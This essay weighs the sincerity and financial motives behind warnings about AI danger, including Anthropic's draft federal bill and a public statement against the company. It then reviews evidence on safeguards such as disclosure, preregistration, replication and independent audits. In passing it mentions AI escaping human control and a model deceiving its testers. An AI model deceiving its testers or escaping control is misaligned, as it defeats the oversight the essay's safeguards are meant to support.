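Coxon deserves a hearing much more than Fitzpatrick did, because he helped to train the models and talked to the people in charge of them. That knowledge would be just as valuable if he had stayed at Anthropic and said the same things. But a researcher can't learn from training today's models how controllable much more powerful ones will be.

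Sincere and well-informed people give very different estimates of the danger from AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80 per cent. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, once put the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at 50 per cent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. Hubinger shares Coxon's fear but expects the danger over a longer period. These people aren't all answering the same question, but their estimates vary too widely for sincerity to be much of a guide to the right number.

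Resignations are also a poor guide to how common these fears are. Alexander counts dozens of people who have left AI companies to warn about AI, while Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees. Journalists don't write about the employees who stay, some of whom, including Hubinger, are worried too.

### Anthropic's draft bill

People who sincerely believe in a danger may still ask for rules that suit them. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, publicly defended it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous, answered him point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

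| What the draft would do | Cimino's defence | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Override some state laws on AI safety | A strong national standard can be broader than separate state laws, and states would keep powers over matters such as child protection | The national standard in the draft was not a very strong one |
| Make the government ask a federal court before it blocks a dangerous model | The power to halt a model is substantial, and courts should guard against its abuse | Some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should block first and argue in court afterwards |
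| Set a threshold for how serious a risk has to be | Anthropic took the threshold from California law | The threshold is too high |

Cimino's reasons are respectable, and all three provisions would also benefit Anthropic. It would have fewer state laws to follow, the government would have to go through a judge to act against its models, and fewer of its risks would meet the threshold.

A company that wanted to shut out small rivals would propose strict, expensive rules. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft for being too lenient, and lenient rules help start-ups as well. If the draft served Anthropic's interests, it did so mainly by restraining the company less, which isn't quite the regulatory capture that Sacks complained about.

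The June shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 makes the company's motives harder to judge. Mowshowitz calls the government's action ad hoc and says it damaged relations with American allies. After the shutdown, Anthropic could want judges involved because it fears abuse of power, because it lost sales, or for both reasons. Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is a serious concern, but thinks Anthropic seems to have put its business first on this point.

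Cimino said that Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to clarify what states could still do, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. A new draft would be a better test of the company's motives than more statements about them, because anyone could compare it with the old one. The test would be especially useful if Anthropic gave up something it wanted to keep.

Mowshowitz doesn't regard Anthropic as a fraud. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he praised it for taking bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice. He described the draft as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a rival bill, but he wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

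An honest executive could come to support a bill that benefits his company if he believes that AI may be catastrophic, that somebody will build it whatever he does, and that his company will be more careful than the others. If all three beliefs are true, anything that helps his company stay ahead also makes the world safer, including more investment and lighter rules. He gains nothing obvious from the first belief, and it may worry him. The third flatters him and makes him rich, so he and everyone listening to him should examine it hardest.

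### The statement against Anthropic's branding

On 18 November 2026, the day before the share offering, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people have signed it.

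The accusation that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is the easiest to check. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that it refers to a change in February, when the company dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary. "Quietly" seems unfair, since critics such as Khlaaf were discussing the change in the press at the time. But the change is important, because if Amodei has held the same beliefs since 2013, they can't explain why his company made the promise and later withdrew it. Competition is a more likely explanation, and the one we would expect from Coxon's argument.

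Anthropic is open about the tension between its warnings and its work. As early as March 2023, it said publicly that nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. According to Coxon, its staff believe they have the best chance of building such systems safely because no rival would act as responsibly. This position is coherent but hard for outsiders to test, because it depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out of the race. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, describes the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

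The signatories have interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models that compete with Anthropic's. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, another competitor, and now runs the AI company River AI. Guillaume Verdon runs the computing company Extropic and founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks and several others lead campaigns or non-profits that depend on donations and attention. They could all gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

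But the signatories don't all gain in the same way, and they disagree about nearly everything else. Some want AI development to stop and others want it to speed up, so no shared cause explains why both groups call Anthropic's branding misleading, though they may share a dislike of the company. Many other signatories, including mathematicians, novelists and moral philosophers, have no obvious stake. They probably also know little about Anthropic that isn't public, so their signatures support a moral judgement more than any factual claim.

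Geoffrey Irving signed even though he is chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, and Coefficient has close personal ties to Anthropic. His signature suggests that philanthropic money doesn't always silence criticism of Anthropic. But Resolution already had its grant, and smaller organisations still waiting for one might be more cautious.

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed. A few months earlier, their institute had graded AI companies on safety and given Anthropic the highest mark, a C+, with a D+ for its preparations against existential danger. Signing and giving Anthropic the top grade are consistent, because the most careful company may still be developing AI too fast. A customer who hears only that Anthropic came top will get a misleading impression of its safety.

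### People who play down the danger

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, says he isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If owning shares were enough to discredit Amodei's warnings, it would discredit LeCun's reassurances too. LeCun seems as sincere as Amodei. He was dismissing fears of an AI takeover many years before he founded his company, although for most of that time he worked for Facebook, which also had a stake in AI.

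Alexander's other tests give similar results for people who aren't worried. A large minority of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of disaster below 10 per cent, so plenty of unworried people have no company to protect. Money therefore can't be the general explanation for either calm or alarm.

The two sides differ more in how directly they benefit from what they say. An executive who says that his product might kill everyone can profit from saying so only in fairly roundabout ways, through hype, trust or the right kind of regulation. One who says that AI is safe and needs no new rules saves money as soon as lawmakers believe him, so his reassurance should count for less than the same words from someone with nothing at stake.

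Sacks's income as a venture capitalist depends on the value of technology companies, which strict rules could reduce. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. He made the remark as congressional elections approached, and AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth. Both men may believe what they say. Coxon apparently gave up a fortune to say that AI isn't safe. Nobody has publicly done the same to say that it is, but people who aren't worried rarely have a reason to resign.

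One way to test a stated reason is to see whether people still apply it when it supports the opposite conclusion. Opponents of safety rules often say that such rules would let China win. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, an essay by a critic who agrees with much of Scott Alexander's case, paraphrases his answer. Alexander estimates that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, whereas chip export policy could decide whether America has 30 times China's computing power or only 1.7 times. Someone who opposes the rules because of China but supports selling chips to China is probably not deciding on the basis of China. The explanation could be money, a general dislike of regulation or inconsistency, but none of these is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

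## Which safeguards make findings less dependent on motives?

Outsiders can rarely establish why someone published a result, so reformers try to make the reason matter less. Researchers can declare their interests, commit to a plan before they see any data, or let others check their work. Funders can give up control over the research they pay for. Most of the evidence about how well these safeguards work comes from medicine and psychology.

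### Declaring interests

Disclosure takes little effort and lets everyone carry on as before, which may be why institutions usually try it first. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested it on 147 students, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Some students guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read.

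One group of advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and for half of them, the guesser saw a note under the advice disclosing this incentive.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
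| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The warning made guessers a little more sceptical. The gap between the advice and the guess grew by about $2.50, but the advice itself rose by $4. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice, or because they felt less guilty once the guesser had been warned.

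The students tended to undervalue the jars, so a guesser who discounted inflated advice could end up further from the true value. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure raised the biased advisers' average suggestion from $236,137 to $255,394, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. It had similar effects on what people earned.

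Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. But Cain is defending his own finding, and his experiments were unrealistic too. Scientists sign their papers, whereas his advisers were anonymous, even in the second experiment, where each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds.

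Doctors sometimes discount research when they learn who paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. Each doctor read about one weak, one middling and one strong trial. The researchers randomly chose which summary named a drug company as the funder, which named the US National Institutes of Health, and which named no funder.

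The doctors recognised the stronger trials and trusted them more. But at every level of rigour they trusted company-funded trials less, and the odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half as high as for a government-funded trial. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* replies that some extra scepticism may be rational, since readers can't tell from a summary whether a company withheld data or left other trials unpublished. Both points seem right. Sponsored drug trials do deserve extra scepticism, but if company funding lowers trust in a rigorous trial as much as in a sloppy one, the company can't reduce that scepticism by working more carefully.

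Two later experiments found no clear effect of disclosure. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials. Naming the funder and the authors' conflicts lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that could easily be chance, though the study was big enough to detect only a large effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate an invented trial. They rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10 with a funding disclosure and 4.76 without one. Yet when asked whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the same psychiatrists gave an average agreement of 8 out of 10.

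The American doctors knew that the experiment was about funding disclosures (NEJM, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, 2012), while the French and Dutch doctors didn't. Readers may therefore use a disclosure mainly when something reminds them to.

Disclosure adds little to a paper by an AI company's own staff, because the company's name is already on it. Readers would learn more from disclosures by university and non-profit researchers, who may have free access to a company's models or hope to work there. Technology researchers often omit such ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta's research blog listed as recipients of its money, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison is rough, since some recipients may have published nothing. The team also found researchers who named a company as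 their funder and then declared that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals ask about ties several times, share a database of the answers and punish omissions.

Readers may also ignore a disclosed tie that they share. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* compares telling academics that a progressive foundation paid for your work to telling the choir that the church did. Coefficient Giving's grantees might likewise ignore a researcher's disclosure that Coefficient paid for her study.

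### Committing to a plan in advance

A researcher registers a study by posting a dated, public plan of what she will measure and what would count as success. If she measures twenty things, she can't later pretend that the one that worked was the one she cared about. The plan also makes it harder for her to abandon the study without anyone noticing.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, while all 25 published later were. The treatment succeeded on the main measure in 17 of the earlier trials (57 per cent) and 2 of the later ones (8 per cent).

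Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. If the researchers could have made that the main measure after seeing the results, 48 to 56 per cent of these trials could have reported success, about the same share as in the earlier trials. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25, so company involvement doesn't seem to have prevented disappointing results.

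Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. None of the trials before 2000 were registered and all the later ones were, so anything else that changed around that time could be responsible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for new treatments to add a benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas it had left most of the earlier ones to outside investigators. And researchers may have tested the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against one alternative, that later trials compared drugs with more effective treatments, because about the same share used a placebo in both periods.

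Some journals offer registered reports, in which the journal reviews a study's plan before the researcher collects any data and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as she follows the plan. She then has less to gain from a positive result. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts more than 300 journals that now offer it.

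*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

A success rate of 96 per cent is suspiciously high, whatever explains the gap. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, and every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, only 80 per cent of studies would succeed. To reach 96 per cent, psychologists would need to run much more powerful studies, leave out failures, or adjust their hypotheses and analyses until something worked. The figure for registered reports requires none of this. If half the hypotheses were true, studies still had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and 5 per cent of the false hypotheses passed by chance, about 43 per cent of studies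 would succeed.

But the gap doesn't measure the effect of registration, because researchers chose the format themselves and may have chosen it for ideas they doubted or for repeating other people's experiments. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers. The registered reports still supported fewer hypotheses, but O'Mahony left the cause open, and matching can't account for what researchers privately expected to find. The evidence on registration without advance review is less consistent in psychology, where some comparisons have found fewer positive results and others no difference.

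*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and about equally novel, which is some evidence against the worry among some researchers that fixed plans make science dull.

Registration also needs enforcement. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies and estimated that the share of medical trials registered rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to only 52 per cent in 2015. Researchers who register may still depart from their plans. One study in Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 election disclosed three dozen departures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also warn that a company could analyse its data privately and invite academics to register a plan only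 if it liked the results.

Registering a plan after seeing the results would be especially easy in AI, where a company can run some experiments on its own model in an afternoon and file the plan that evening. A plan would be more credible if the company filed it before it finished training the model, or if an outside group kept the test questions secret. Journals can take months to review a plan, so a funder or an independent evaluator would probably have to review it instead.

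Registration suits questions that come up with every new model, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. It would have done little to uncover the break-ins of 2026, because nobody had set out to study them. Companies could publish a list of every planned test they start, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose for technology companies' experiments in general. Outsiders could then see which results were never published, even if the details stayed private.

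### Repeating the work

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers with new evidence. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, and the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Low statistical power can't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

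A failed replication can cast doubt on a finding without showing whether the first researcher was dishonest, careless or unlucky. Readers often don't need to know which, so replication is useful when motives are in dispute. The first result may still be right, since the second study may differ in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions of success, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent. Someone with a stake in the answer could pick whichever definition suited them, so replicators need to choose one before they start.

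Outsiders can cheaply repeat an experiment on a public model as long as the company keeps the model available. But a second team usually gets less credit than the first, so somebody has to pay for the work. A funder or government could reserve money for repeating any experiment it plans to base a major decision on.

Another safeguard is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people in 2024. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might change people's minds. Neither side changed its forecast much, and the participants expected the answer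 to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

People who disagree about the year 2100 may share too little evidence. Adversarial collaboration seems more promising for narrower disputes, such as whether a training method has stopped a model from deceiving its testers. A company researcher who believes in the method and an outside critic could agree on a test, and then neither could easily dismiss the result.

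### Access and audits

Outsiders can check private models and data only if a company lets them in, and their independence depends heavily on the company's terms. For the 2020 election project, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

In a newer project, Meta is giving four laboratories data about teenagers who use its platforms, but it does not let them ask what the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research suggests that what teenagers see is the important part. It found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. Even if the four laboratories make no mistakes, they could miss that kind of harm.

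Bak-Coleman and colleagues would rather have a board with no ties to the company decide who gets access. Researchers could analyse sensitive data in a secure facility, as they already do with American census records. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for mandatory access to data from large online platforms. The same approach could work for AI models. The company could object when a report would reveal a trade secret, and somebody else would decide whether the objection is reasonable. METR currently negotiates such matters with the companies it examines, and they can refuse.

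Two recent sets of rules on AI cover outside testing, but both let the company choose the evaluator. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. There are exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to hire any.

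An AI evaluator that also sold consulting or training data to the company it was evaluating would have a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms had a similar incentive. According to Cain's dissertation, they also sold advice to the companies they audited, and by 2000 many earned more from the advice than from the audits. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose the errors when Enron overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. For AI, a regulator could choose the evaluator and pay it from a fee on all developers. But there are few qualified evaluators, and banning them from other paid work for the companies would make it harder for them to keep their expertise up to date.

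### Changing who pays and who decides

Don Moore, one of Cain's co-authors, concluded from their experiments that people should try to eliminate conflicts of interest, not merely disclose them, according to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. Four ways to eliminate them could work in AI safety, though each has a drawback.

Donors can pool their money, as OpenAI and others have done in the British government's Alignment Project. A researcher who upsets a company that supplies a fifth of a fund risks less than one who depends on that company alone. But donors can still leave, so a fund that wants their next gift has reason to avoid upsetting them. Researchers are better protected when donors commit money irrevocably for many years, although the fund can then be stuck with outdated priorities.

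Donors can also choose the subject and let an independent panel choose the projects. This is slower than letting staff approve grants, as Coefficient Giving does, and the panel may know less than the donor's staff. The panel can also unintentionally reintroduce the donor's preferences if it rewards researchers for long publication records that the donor's earlier grants paid for. One remedy is to reject the clearly weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. This would probably lose little in AI safety, where Baig and colleagues found that experts can barely agree on which proposals are better.

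Recusal means that a person with a tie to an applicant leaves the decision to others. It works well when ties are rare. But if each member of a five-person panel has a close tie to 30 per cent of applicants, and the members' ties are independent of each other, about five applications in six will require at least one member to step aside. The members who know the field best will tend to step aside most often. Recusal also doesn't help when everyone on the panel shares the same tie, such as dependence on the same funder.

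Finally, a rule could bar evaluators from owning shares in the companies they test. A university researcher would lose almost nothing, but the rule may exclude someone who has just left Anthropic and can't yet sell most of her shares. Putting the shares in a trust wouldn't help, because she would still know what they were. She could still explain the company's systems to the evaluators without taking part in their conclusions. Inside a company, a general ban would drive away staff whose shares are worth millions. The company could instead give only the few people who approve new models a fixed cash payment in place of new shares, though they would still want to keep their jobs.

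Independence of this kind also needs money, and outsiders have far less than companies do. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, though mostly on its products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put US federal grants for misinformation research at $267 million over four years.

### Changing motives or checking results

These safeguards deal with different problems, so strengthening one can't always make up for the lack of another.

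| Problem | Changing who pays or decides | Registration and outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | Little help | Replication can catch them |
| Unwelcome results that stay unpublished | Gives researchers less reason to hide them | A list of planned tests shows what is missing |
| A funder who supports only convenient methods | Arm's-length grants can help | Little help, because each study may be sound |
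| Questions that nobody studies | Independent money can pay for them | No help, because there is nothing to check |
| A mistaken belief that a whole field shares | Helps only if the money reaches people who disagree | Sceptics can test it if they have access |
| Forecasts about the distant future | Some help | Little help until the date arrives |

Money is only one of several motives. A researcher who sells her shares may still want a promotion, and METR, which refuses donations from AI companies' staff, still needs the companies' permission to examine their models. Recruiting people who care more about truth isn't a complete answer either, because in Bright's model such people can be tempted to lie for a good cause. Outside checks can expose a false result whether the researcher wanted money, fame or a safer world.

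But the people who check findings also have motives and need funding. An AI company will rarely fund a serious search for a flaw that would delay its next product, and a foundation convinced of a danger may not think to fund people who doubt it. Changes to funding therefore matter most when they pay for work that would otherwise not happen, such as repeating a company's reassuring experiment or studying a harm that neither companies nor large donors care much about.
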